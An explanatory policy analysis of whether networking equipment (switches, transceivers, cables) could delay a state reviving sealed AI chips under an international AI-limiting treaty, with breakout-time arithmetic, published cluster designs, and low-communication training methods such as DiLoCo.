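# Networking equipment as a bottleneck when stored AI chips are brought back into use

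## What does it take to revive stored AI chips, and where does networking come in?

Companies train large AI models on AI accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors specialised for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A large training run uses thousands of chips at once, and they have to exchange results constantly. The data travels over a networking fabric made up of adapters, cables, switches that forward data among many ports, and optical transceivers that turn electrical signals into light for fibre cables and back again. Several researchers have proposed treaties that would limit AI training by controlling the chips. Such a treaty could leave a state with more chips than it may use, and the surplus could be kept in monitored storage instead of being destroyed. A state that later broke or left the treaty would already own the chips, but it might lack the networking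 equipment needed to make thousands of them work together.

Agreements of this kind became more politically realistic in 2026. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, report that on July 28 over a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario for such a deal, called Plan A. In the summary given in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Parties that expect to restart development have a reason to keep their hardware.

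### Surplus chips and sealed storage

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with commentary by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk. The treaty would ban every training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps), somewhat less than developers used for near-frontier models in mid-2025. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to sit in a declared facility open to inspectors. Running existing models would stay legal, so many chips would still be used, but those that companies bought for ever larger training runs would lose that purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch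 AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

The MIRI draft has no separate rules for storage, but some of its provisions come close. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance that hardware is not doing prohibited work, the owner must power it off, and inspectors or other approved mechanisms must continually check that it stays off. Surplus, broken and decommissioned chips count as working chips until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. An earlier proposal, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), explicitly covers storage. It would confine data-centre-quality AI chips to factories, data centres, storage facilities and elimination facilities, with time limits on transit between them.

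Sealed storage means keeping equipment switched off under tamper-evident seals, cameras or inspectors, so that other parties notice if anyone removes it. The methods are old. The International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on over 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. For AI chips, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms describes inspectors who visit data centres to count chips and examine them for tampering. Seals and cameras give other parties prompt notice if a government empties a warehouse on its own territory, but they cannot stop it from doing so. The value of that notice depends on how much the government still has to do before it can use the chips.

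### Breakout time, and the case for destroying the chips

Breakout time is the time between a state's decision to break or leave an agreement and the outcome the agreement exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues take that outcome to be superintelligence, and they measure from when a group starts trying to build it to when it succeeds. Nobody knows how much training building superintelligence would take. It is easier to estimate the hardware part of the interval, which ends when a training job of some stated size is running.

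Other governments need the interval to respond. The draft treaty lists sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military action against the hardware. Sanctions take months to work, so a very short breakout would leave mainly sabotage and military action. Gan, an economist, modeled a related problem in which one country pauses while its rival advances in secret. In Gan's example, the rival initially needs 12 months to catch up. Computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and by month 24 the catch-up time has fallen to 5.74 months, below the 6.89 months needed to sustain voluntary cooperation. These figures come from an illustrative calibration and are not forecasts, and the model assumes the rival can use its new capacity immediately. If that capacity were in storage and took two or three months to revive,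 the delay would be a large fraction of the catch-up time.

Idle chips can also pose a risk when an agreement ends lawfully. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports a warning from the AI Futures Project that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast AI progress once the agreement lapses.

Scher and colleagues concede that destroying surplus chips would lengthen breakout time, because a violator would first have to learn to make AI chips, which is slow and hard to hide. If existing chips and the chip supply chain both disappeared, they write, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They still prefer monitored use, because the chips can run today's models for medicine, research and commerce, and they think inspectors can track the chips and verify what they do. In their view, the longer breakout time therefore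 doesn't clearly justify destroying the chips. At their 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, destroying 100,000 of them would mean losing about $3 billion of hardware.

Their estimate of a decade is a judgement they don't support with a calculation, and it assumes that the factories are lost as well as the chips. A state that still had working chip factories could replace destroyed chips much sooner. Choussat and Khoja would keep more chips in use by placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the AI companies, with access to logs, code and hardware. Under that plan, few chips might need to be stored unless the inspectors lost access.

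The draft treaty's withdrawal clause requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, either hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. A state that obeyed would have nothing to revive. The danger comes from a state that ignores the clause. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted the sanctions that followed. To guard against such a state, they mention remote kill switches, licences that several countries must renew, and placing the chips in third countries. Withholding the other parts of a cluster would add another obstacle and be cheaper than destruction, because the chips would keep their value for a later, lawful restart.

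### From broken seals to a running training job

A state that wants to train a large model on stored chips has to complete six steps.

1. **Recover the chips.** Workers break the seals, move the servers out of storage and look for damage.
2. **Provide power and cooling.** Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 would need around 100 megawatts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI data in which the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned one at gigawatt scale will take 12.
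3. **Obtain networking.** The state finds, buys or makes enough switches, adapters, transceivers and cables for the cluster it has in mind.
4. **Install.** Technicians mount the servers in racks and connect them to power, cooling and the network.
5. **Test.** Engineers run trial jobs and replace faulty parts until the cluster can carry a large job reliably. Installation and testing together make up the bring-up of a cluster.
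6. **Train.** The state runs the job.

The last step can be short. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the same efficiency, 100,000 of them would pass 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, in about 12 days, and 10^27 in about four months. These times depend heavily on the assumed efficiency, since chips that wait for data from one another do not run at half their peak speed. For the smaller runs, though, preparation would take up most of the breakout time.

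The amount of preparation needed depends on how the chips are stored under the treaty. If the owner only powers down the data centre, as the MIRI draft would allow, the racks, cooling and cables all stay in place. The state could then skip most of steps 1 to 4, switch the data centre back on and start testing. Networking can delay the revival only if the treaty requires the chips to be separated from their network, for example by moving the servers to a warehouse and the switches elsewhere, or by destroying the switches.

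### The critical path

The critical path of a project is its slowest chain of necessary steps, and only a delay on that chain delays the whole project. In a hypothetical case, a state needs four months to equip a hall with power and cooling and six months to get switches and transceivers, and it can do both at once. Bring-up takes another two months and cannot start until both are complete, so the cluster is ready after eight months. If the state hires more electricians and finishes the hall in two months, the cluster still takes eight months because it has to wait for the switches. If a treaty delays the switches by three months, the cluster is ready after eleven months.

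Now suppose the state bought its switches in advance. The hall, which takes four months, becomes the longer step, and the cluster is ready after six months. A measure that denied the state access to its switches for three months would not delay the cluster, because the hall would still not be ready.

In general, let $C$ be the time to recover the chips, $P$ the time for power and cooling, $N$ the time to obtain networking, $B$ the bring-up and $R$ the training run. If the first three proceed in parallel, the total is

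$$T = \max(C, P, N) + B + R.$$

A treaty measure that delays networking by $d$ then adds $\max(C, P, N+d) - \max(C, P, N)$, which can be anywhere from zero to $d$. This simplifies real projects, in which a builder can fit out one hall before the parts for another arrive, and the first chips can start work before all the cables are delivered.

Preparation can also make the warning that other parties receive shorter than the breakout time. A state that has secretly decided to leave the agreement can build a powered hall for ordinary cloud services and order switches for it without touching a seal. Breakout time includes those months, but the other parties may notice nothing until the seals break, when the state has only the unfinished steps left before its training run. The problem is acute for networking equipment because ordinary data centres also use switches and optical transceivers.

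### Networking in the existing proposals

Researchers have mostly considered networking as a way to restrict chips that stay in operation. Scher and colleagues note that, with 2025 algorithms, training requires much higher bandwidth than inference (running a finished model), so slow cables between chips allow inference but effectively rule out training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes disconnecting the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second, and replacing them with copper links that carry about 100 megabytes per second, a four-thousandth of the speed. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found limits on bandwidth or latency in five of them. Their comparison has categories for export controls on AI chips and on chipmaking machines, but none for the stock of networking equipment.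 One proposal includes export controls on non-AI chips, which might cover the chips inside network switches.

There is also reason to doubt that networking would hold a determined state back for long. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume that developers will be able to train large models across many scattered data centres with minimal loss of efficiency. If that is right, a state could do without much of the fast network that a single large cluster needs. But they chose this pessimistic assumption so that their verification schemes would work even in bad conditions, and they do not present it as a finding about current methods.

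There appears to be no dedicated study of when networking is the longest step in reviving stored chips, or of whether a treaty can make it so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists lengthening breakout times among its open research questions and suggests dismantling data centres, chips or chip production, but it doesn't estimate how much time each would add. Much of any answer has to come from supply data, the record of how quickly companies have built clusters, and arithmetic. The result will be rougher than an estimate from a study of actual stored chips, but nobody can do that study yet because no state has put its AI chips under seal.

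## What networking equipment does a large training cluster need?

AI chips in a cluster exchange data over two networks. The scale-up network connects the chips within a server or rack through very fast, short links. The scale-out network connects servers or racks into a cluster through slower links that can cross a building. In Nvidia's current products, the whole scale-up network is in the same server or rack as the chips, but most of the scale-out network consists of separate switches and cables. If a treaty moved Nvidia racks to a warehouse, their scale-up networks would move with them, so a state that later removed the racks would mainly have to find scale-out equipment.

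### The scale-up network inside a rack

Nvidia calls its scale-up links NVLink. According to Nvidia, they carry a total of 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per GPU, counting both directions, in the Hopper generation (which includes the H100), 1,800 GB/s in the later Blackwell generation, and 3,600 GB/s in Rubin, the 2026 generation. NVLink connects eight GPUs in a Hopper server. Blackwell and Rubin also come in racks where it connects 72.

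The GB200 NVL72 is a Blackwell rack of this kind. In Nvidia's (2025) reference architecture, the rack holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine switch trays with two NVLink switch chips each. Every GPU has 18 links, one to each switch chip, so data passes through only one switch chip on its way to any other GPU in the rack. The trays plug into cartridges of copper cable at the back. The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 keeps this layout. Nvidia says that rack has 5,000 copper cables, over two miles in total, and weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes).

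An inspector could disable most of the scale-up network by removing the switch trays. Removing one or two would not be enough, because a Vera Rubin rack keeps running with several missing. Nvidia designed the trays to be replaced while the rack is running, so a state that got them back could reinstall them quickly.

A stored rack with its switch trays in place is already a small training cluster. Nvidia's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists a training speed of 140 petaFLOPS (1.4 × 10^17 operations per second) in an 8-bit format for eight Rubin GPUs, or about 1.26 × 10^18 for a rack of 72. A single Vera Rubin rack would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days without links to other racks, if it ran at half that speed, as Scher and colleagues assumed.

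### Scale-up networks that span several racks

Nvidia plans to extend NVLink beyond the rack. Its Rubin Ultra NVL576 will use copper and optical links to join eight racks of 72 GPUs each. Huawei and Google already spread their scale-up networks over many racks, which would make it easier to separate part of the network from the chips under a treaty.

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a system of 16 racks, 12 holding the chips and four holding only switches. Each of the 48 servers has eight AI chips and seven small switch chips. Each of these switch chips has 16 links to a second tier of 112 switch chips in the four separate racks, for a total of 5,376 links. *StrataCL* (2026) confirms that the first-tier switches connect the eight chips within a server, while traffic between servers depends on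 the second tier. If inspectors removed the four switch racks, the scale-up network would split into 48 groups of eight chips. The servers would still have other connections. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), the system has three separate networks, one of them an ordinary cloud network for outside traffic.

Each of Google's TPUs links directly to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, without switches of this type, and data passes from chip to chip. Copper cables connect 64 chips within a rack. Optical links connect the racks through optical circuit switches, which use small movable mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. Google's TPU v4 system joined 4,096 chips with 48 such switches, and its later Ironwood system can join 9,216 chips. Google calls such a system a pod. Engineers also use the word more generally for a group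 of chips with fast links among themselves and slower links, or none, to other groups. A stored TPU rack would keep its 64-chip grid. To rebuild a pod, a state would need transceivers and fibre, plus either optical circuit switches or a fixed pattern of cables between the racks.

### Adapters and switches

The scale-out network begins at the network adapter, a device in the server that passes data between the chips and a cable. A GB200 rack has one adapter per GPU, and each adapter carries 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) in each direction. A Vera Rubin rack has two 800 Gb/s adapters per GPU, and Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the total as 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s) for each GPU. This equals 200 gigabytes per second (GB/s) each way, while NVLink in the same rack carries 1,800 GB/s each way per GPU. The scale-up network of a Vera Rubin rack is therefore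 nine times as fast as its connection to the rest of the cluster, and in a GB200 rack it is 18 times as fast.

From the adapter, data travels to a switch, usually over either InfiniBand, which comes from supercomputing, or Ethernet, the standard in nearly all other data-centre networks. Both now offer remote direct memory access, which lets an adapter write data into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Nvidia sells switches for both standards. Its current InfiniBand model, the Quantum-X800, has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s. Its new Ethernet switch, Spectrum-6, handles 102.4 Tb/s, enough for 128 ports of 800 Gb/s and twice as much as the previous generation. The first buyers of Spectrum-6 include Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company.

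A state could train a frontier model using Ethernet instead of InfiniBand. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes the Ethernet networks of the largest training clusters at OpenAI and Microsoft, where developers have trained frontier models. One of the paper's measurements comes from the start of a job on 75,000 GPUs. Its protocol, MRC, spreads each transfer over many paths and stops using a path when it loses packets. MRC works with switches built on either Nvidia or Broadcom chips, and the companies have released the specification for anyone to use.

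The adapters in storage could still limit the choice. Nvidia's ConnectX-9, the adapter in its Rubin systems, supports both InfiniBand and Ethernet, so a state could connect those servers to whichever switches it could obtain. Araujo and colleagues implemented MRC on several adapters, including the ConnectX-8, but they do not list the ConnectX-7, which Nvidia put into its GB200 trays. Owners of older servers might have to replace the adapters or use a less resilient protocol.

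### Cables, transceivers and co-packaged optics

Copper cable is the simplest link between two ports, but at these speeds the electrical signal fades within a few metres, which limits copper to links inside a rack and sometimes between a server and the nearest switch. For such short links, *MixNet* (2025) finds that copper cables are cheaper than separate transceivers and fibre, as are optical cables with transceivers permanently attached. Either option lowers the total cost of the network only slightly.

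Longer links use glass fibre, with an optical transceiver at each end. Most transceivers are small modules that technicians plug into a port. Inside, a laser produces light, a modulator imprints the data on it, and a photodiode turns incoming light back into an electrical signal. A signal-processing chip corrects distortions. Some newer modules omit that chip to save power on short links and leave more of the correction to the switch. Vallo reports in *Optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* that manufacturers shipped over 55 million modules of 400 Gb/s or more for data communication in 2025. The most common new type runs at 800 Gb/s, and Vallo's firm, Yole Group, forecasts more than 10 million 1.6 Tb/s modules for 2026.

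Co-packaged optics may eventually replace many of these plug-in modules. The manufacturer builds the optical parts into the switch, beside the switch chip, and fibres connect directly to the switch. This saves power because the electrical signal travels only a very short distance. Nvidia offers Spectrum-6 with either co-packaged optics or ordinary ports for plug-in modules. Plug-in modules will remain important for some time. Yole Group expected no material effect on their sales over the following three years, and Liu (2026), in *CPO delays may shift AI networking demand, not derail it*, reports concerns that uneven manufacturing yields could delay co-packaged optics further.

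### The fat-tree layout

A switch has far fewer ports than a large cluster has chips, so engineers arrange many switches in tiers. In a simple tree, all traffic between distant branches would have to squeeze through a few links near the top. A fat tree avoids this by giving every tier as much total capacity as the tier below it. Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, showed how to build one entirely from identical, inexpensive switches. With switches of $k$ ports, it works as follows:

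1. Each switch in the lowest tier, called a leaf switch, connects to $k/2$ chips and uses its other $k/2$ ports for links upward.
2. A block consists of $k/2$ leaf switches and $k/2$ second-tier switches, called spine switches, with a link between every leaf and every spine. It serves $(k/2)^2$ chips.
3. The full network has $k$ blocks. Above them are $(k/2)^2$ core switches, each with one link to every block.

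The totals are

$$\text{chips} = k\left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{k^3}{4}, \qquad \text{switches} = k \cdot k + \left(\frac{k}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{5k^2}{4}.$$

Capacity stays the same from tier to tier, so the network needs three links per chip: one between the chip and a leaf, one between the leaves and spines, and one between the spines and cores.

For $k = 64$, with one port per chip, a block has 32 leaf and 32 spine switches and serves 1,024 chips. The 64 blocks together contain 65,536 chips and 4,096 switches, and the 1,024 core switches bring the total to 5,120. If all 196,608 links are optical, with a module at each end, the network needs 393,216 transceivers, or six per chip. Copper cables between the chips and the leaf switches would reduce this to 262,144, or four per chip. If every switch instead had co-packaged optics, only the 65,536 modules at the servers would remain.

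A state with fewer parts could build only part of the tree. Each block works on its own, so 64 switches are enough for a cluster of 1,024 chips. The state could also install fewer spine and core switches, which would keep all the chips connected but reduce the bandwidth between distant ones. Growing beyond 65,536 chips with the same switches requires a fourth tier. That takes 40% more switches per chip, according to *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks* (2026).

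### Published cluster designs

The number of switches in a real cluster can differ widely from the textbook count. The next table compares the worked example with three published designs, counting only the switches that connect the chips for training.

| Design | Chips | Switches | Switches per 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tiers, 64 ports per switch | 65,536 | 5,120 | 78 |
| Two tiers, eight parallel networks | 65,536 | 3,072 | 47 |
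| Nvidia GB200 racks, three tiers | 9,216 | 1,040 | 113 |
| Nvidia Rubin servers, two tiers | 4,608 | 100 | 22 |

The design with eight parallel networks comes from Araujo and colleagues. They start from a switch with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s and divide each port into eight ports of 100 Gb/s, which gives the switch 512 ports. They divide each adapter in the same way and connect each of its eight ports to a separate network. With 512 ports per switch, two tiers can connect 131,072 GPUs, and the cluster needs two-thirds of the optics and three-fifths of the switches of a three-tier network with the same bandwidth. Traffic management is more complicated, because the adapters have to spread data evenly over all eight networks, which MRC does.

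Nvidia's GB200 design uses 1,040 switches (512 leaf, 384 spine and 144 core) for 9,216 GPUs. The textbook formula would give 720 switches of 64 ports. Nvidia's design needs more mainly because every rack has its own leaf switches, and each serves 18 GPUs although it has room for 32. This wastes ports but keeps the wiring regular.

The Rubin design uses servers with eight GPUs and one 800 Gb/s port per GPU. Nvidia's *Major Components* lists 64 leaf switches, 36 spine switches and 9,216 fibre cables for 4,608 GPUs. It also lists 4,608 transceivers at the servers and another 4,608 between the two tiers of switches. It lists 2,034 for the leaf ports that face the servers, probably a typo for 2,304, since each of these transceivers serves two cables. With that correction, the network has 11,520 transceivers, or 2.5 per GPU. This is fewer than the four cable ends per GPU in a two-tier network because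 most of the transceivers handle two ends each. Separate networks for storage and management add at least 40 Ethernet switches, because a training job also has to read its data and save copies of the model.

Switches with more ports explain much of the difference between Nvidia's two designs. For 9,216 GPUs, Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists 128 leaf and 64 spine switches for the Rubin servers. That is less than a fifth of the total for the same number of GB200 GPUs, although each Rubin GPU has twice the bandwidth. A treaty that limited the number of switches but not their capacity would soon become much weaker.

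### Networking's share of the cost

*Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) estimates that a three-tier network for 65,536 adapters of 1.6 Tb/s would cost about $10,300 per adapter, with transceivers accounting for 70% of that. A two-tier network with eight parallel parts would cost about $5,100 per adapter. Both estimates assume prices of $40,000 per switch and $1,200 per transceiver, and exclude the adapters themselves.

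Wang and colleagues don't give the price of the chips, but networking's share of the cost can be estimated for the H100 generation. *Opus* (2026) prices a 400 Gb/s transceiver at $719, so the six needed for each chip cost about $4,300. The worked example also needs one switch for every 12.8 chips, which adds about $3,100 per chip at $40,000 per switch. Networking therefore costs about $7,400 per chip. An H100 costs roughly $31,000 at the price Scher and colleagues use, so networking would make up 19% of the combined cost. Wang and colleagues assume only $200 for a 400 Gb/s transceiver, which would lower the share to 12%. Including the rest of the servers, the building and the power supply would lower networking's share further.

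On these estimates, the network for 65,536 H100s costs $280–490 million, and the chips cost about $2 billion. Destroying the network would therefore mean losing equipment worth at most about a quarter as much as the chips.

### What goes into storage with the chips

How much of the network accompanies the chips depends on the manufacturer and on whether inspectors store whole racks or individual servers.

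| Part | Usual location | When the chip racks go into storage |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink switches and copper cartridges | Same server or rack as the GPUs | Go with the chips |
| Network adapters | Compute trays or servers | Go with the chips |
| Transceivers at the server end | Plugged into the adapters | Can go or stay |
| Leaf, spine and core switches | Mostly separate racks | Stay behind |
| Transceivers at the switch end | Plugged into the switches | Stay behind |
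| Fibre between racks | Building | Stays behind |
| Huawei's second-tier scale-up switches | Four separate racks | Stay behind |
| Google's optical circuit switches | Separate from the TPU racks | Stay behind |

The boundary isn't always this clear. A rack diagram from Hot Chips (2025), a conference on chip design, shows switches at the top of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks. These switches would go into storage with the racks unless inspectors removed them. If inspectors took servers out of an NVL72 rack one tray at a time, the servers would lose the NVLink connections between trays, because the switch trays and copper cartridges would stay in the rack. By contrast, an eight-GPU server would keep its NVLink switches when moved.

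Networking equipment that stays in the building can remain useful to the owner, especially if the treaty lets some of the chips keep running there. Nvidia's *Network Fabrics* recommends that customers who install fewer servers than a standard block holds still install all of the block's switches and the cables between them. A data centre that followed this advice could have an ordinary commercial reason to keep unused network capacity. Cisco's design for GB300 racks lets the builder connect each rack to one network through 72 ports of 400 Gb/s, or to two parallel networks through 144. An owner with both networks could run the permitted chips on one and hold the other in reserve.

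## How much can the chips do with too little networking?

A state that has recovered its chips but only part of its network can start training before the rest arrives, though the run will be slower. How much slower depends on how developers divide the work among the chips, because each method produces a different amount of network traffic.

### Dividing a training run among chips

Training takes many thousands of steps. In each step, the model makes predictions about a batch of text, which is split into tokens (words or parts of words). A calculation that runs in reverse, called the backward pass, then produces a gradient for every parameter, a number that gives the direction and size of the adjustment the parameter needs. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, and one chip would be far too slow anyway, so developers combine several ways of splitting the work across chips.

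In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups add up their gradients so every copy changes in the same way. Each group therefore has to send and receive about as much data as the model contains once per step, however much text it has processed.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layers. One group of chips computes the first few layers and passes the activations (the intermediate results for each token) to the group that holds the next few. Gradients return along the same route. This traffic grows with the number of tokens and the number of values that represent each token, but not with the total number of parameters.

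Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. Each chip computes a partial result for every token, and the chips must add up these results before they can start on the next layer. They usually do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, so a model with 126 layers needs about 500 of these sums, one after another, for each portion of text. The chips are mostly idle during each sum, so developers keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up network, where the links are fastest. They usually do the same with expert parallelism, which they use for models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks on different chips.

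### The traffic of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024 with 405 billion parameters, is no longer near the frontier, but Meta published unusually detailed figures about its training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, used them to estimate how much data has to pass between groups of chips. For most of the run, Meta used pods of 128 H100s, each with a full copy of the model. A step took about 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per gradient, each pod had to exchange

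$$405 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 810\ \text{GB per step}, \qquad \frac{810\ \text{GB}}{6.2\ \text{s}} \approx 131\ \text{GB/s}$$

in each direction. An H100 normally has its own 400 Gb/s adapter, which carries 50 GB/s each way, so the pod's installed scale-out capacity is 128 × 50 = 6,400 GB/s. The exchange between pods needs only about 2% of that.

Two per cent is a minimum. It assumes that a central server adds up the gradients, so each pod sends its gradients once and receives the total once. Developers more often use a ring, in which the pods pass partial sums around a circle. Each of $n$ pods then sends $2(n-1)/n$ times the size of the gradients. For 128 pods, that is nearly twice as much, or 4% of the installed capacity. Using four bytes per gradient instead of two would double this to about 8%. The calculation also spreads the exchange evenly over the step, although no gradients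 exist until the backward pass begins.

Tensor parallelism makes traffic inside the pod much heavier. Meta divided each copy of the model into 16 pipeline stages and ran each stage on one server, using tensor parallelism among the server's eight chips. In each step a pod processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, and the model represents each token by 16,384 two-byte values, so one full set of activations is 4.3 GB. Each server passes that amount to the next stage once per step. But every sum among the eight chips requires each chip to send about 7.5 GB, and a stage of eight layers needs 32 sums per step. Each chip therefore sends 240 GB per step for these sums, or 39 GB/s on average, compared with about 1 GB/s for the gradients.

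| Type of traffic | Average per eight-chip server, each way | Usual network |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | about 310 GB/s | Scale-up (NVLink) |
| Gradients between pods | 8 GB/s, or 16 GB/s in a ring | Scale-out |
| Activations between pipeline stages | 0.7 GB/s | Scale-out |

The tensor traffic takes about half a second per step over NVLink, which gives a Hopper chip 450 GB/s each way. It would take nearly five seconds over the 400 Gb/s adapters, and the chips would spend most of that time waiting.

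This matters for a treaty because the heaviest traffic runs over the part of the network that is stored with the chips. The scale-out traffic in the table is about 17 GB/s per server. Each server has eight 400 Gb/s links, and a single one could carry three times that much. Meta's 16,384 chips filled 2,048 servers. With one link per server, 96 switches of 64 ports could connect them in two tiers at full bandwidth. The three-tier layout with one link per chip needs 1,280 switches. By this arithmetic, a state that had lost nine-tenths of its switches could still run a job like Meta's at close to full speed.

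Builders have good reasons to install more bandwidth, since links break, traffic comes in bursts, and models that use expert parallelism across servers can need much more. The estimate applies to a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) whose developers have arranged the work to suit a low-bandwidth network. Still, it suggests that a treaty measure would have to remove nearly all of the scale-out network to have a large effect.

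### How waiting reduces efficiency

Let efficiency $e$ be the fraction of their time that the chips spend on useful computation instead of waiting for data:

$$e = \frac{T_\text{comp}}{T_\text{comp} + T_\text{wait}}.$$

If the chips cannot compute while they exchange data, $T_\text{wait}$ is the whole communication time $T_\text{comm}$. If they can do both at once, they wait only for the part of the exchange that outlasts the computation, so $e$ stays at 100% until $T_\text{comm}$ exceeds $T_\text{comp}$ and is $T_\text{comp}/T_\text{comm}$ beyond that point. A training run takes $1/e$ times as long as it would on a perfect network, which lengthens the last stage of a breakout. This $e$ accounts only for waiting, not for the separate assumption that chips reach half their peak speed while working.

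The next table applies the formula to the Llama example, with a computing time of 6.2 seconds per step and 810 GB to exchange.

| Bandwidth per pod, each way | Time per exchange | $e$ without overlap | $e$ with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,400 GB/s (all 128 adapters) | 0.13 s | 98% | 100% |
| 131 GB/s | 6.2 s | 50% | 100% |
| 50 GB/s (one adapter) | 16 s | 28% | 38% |
| 12.5 GB/s (100 Gb/s) | 65 s | 9% | 10% |
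| 1.25 GB/s (10 Gb/s) | 650 s | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, 128 pods together accomplish little more than one pod working alone. Poor networking can't reduce a state's output below that of one pod, because the state can always disconnect the pods and use one at full efficiency. A large run that takes 128 well-connected pods two months would take a single pod 21 years. But for a smaller run, one isolated pod of 128 H100s at half of its peak 8-bit speed would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months.

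Developers can also make each pod process more text between exchanges by using a larger batch, but this works only up to a point. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the quality of ordinary data-parallel training fell quickly once the batch grew beyond its best size.

### Low-communication training

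Researchers at Google DeepMind found a better way to exchange data less often in 2023. Their method, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), lets the copies of the model drift apart for a while before it brings them back together:

1. Every group of chips starts from the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for $H$ steps, without contacting the others.
2. Each group calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends the difference.
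3. A second optimizer averages the differences and applies the result to the last shared copy, with some momentum from earlier rounds.
4. All groups receive the new shared copy and carry on.

Total traffic falls by a factor of $H$. In the Llama example with $H = 100$, a pod would compute for 620 seconds between exchanges, which would raise efficiency on a 10 Gb/s link from 1% to 49% without overlap, or to 96% with it.

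The original method still sent the whole model at once. Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, divided the model into fragments sent in turn, let the chips keep computing while each fragment was being sent, and compressed each value to four bits. In their simulations, models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters reached 95% efficiency with 1–5 Gb/s between groups, while ordinary data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s respectively.

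Google's newest version also does not require the groups to keep pace with one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, trained a model of 12 billion parameters with eight groups of chips spread over four regions of the United States. The bandwidth between the sites was 2–5 Gb/s (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*). The run went about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data centre, while ordinary data-parallel training over the same links was more than ten times slower. The team calls the comparison with data-parallel training "somewhat contrived", since a company planning a large run of that kind would have reserved more bandwidth.

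| Study | Largest real run | Groups | Bandwidth between groups | Quality compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douillard and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | 2 | Simulated | Similar |
| Charles and colleagues | 10 billion | 2 and 4 | Simulated | Loss 0.19% lower with 2 groups, 0.29% higher with 4 |
| *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* | 12 billion for speed, 9 billion for quality | 8 | 2–5 Gb/s in the 12-billion run | Text benchmarks 68.0 against 67.8, image benchmarks 55.3 against 56.2 |

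Loss measures a model's prediction errors, so lower is better. A small increase in loss can be equivalent to a larger percentage cut in compute. By the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, a 0.29% higher loss corresponds to roughly 6% less compute. When a model with 2.4 billion parameters was trained in eight groups, its loss was 1.1% higher, which corresponds to about 21% less compute. A state in a hurry would probably accept either increase in loss.

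A revived stockpile might contain several generations of hardware. In the 2026 work, one run successfully mixed two generations of TPU, even though the slowest groups trailed the fastest by 18%. Old or badly stored chips might also fail often. In a simulation from the same study, with 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, eight decoupled groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can drop faulty chips and continue.

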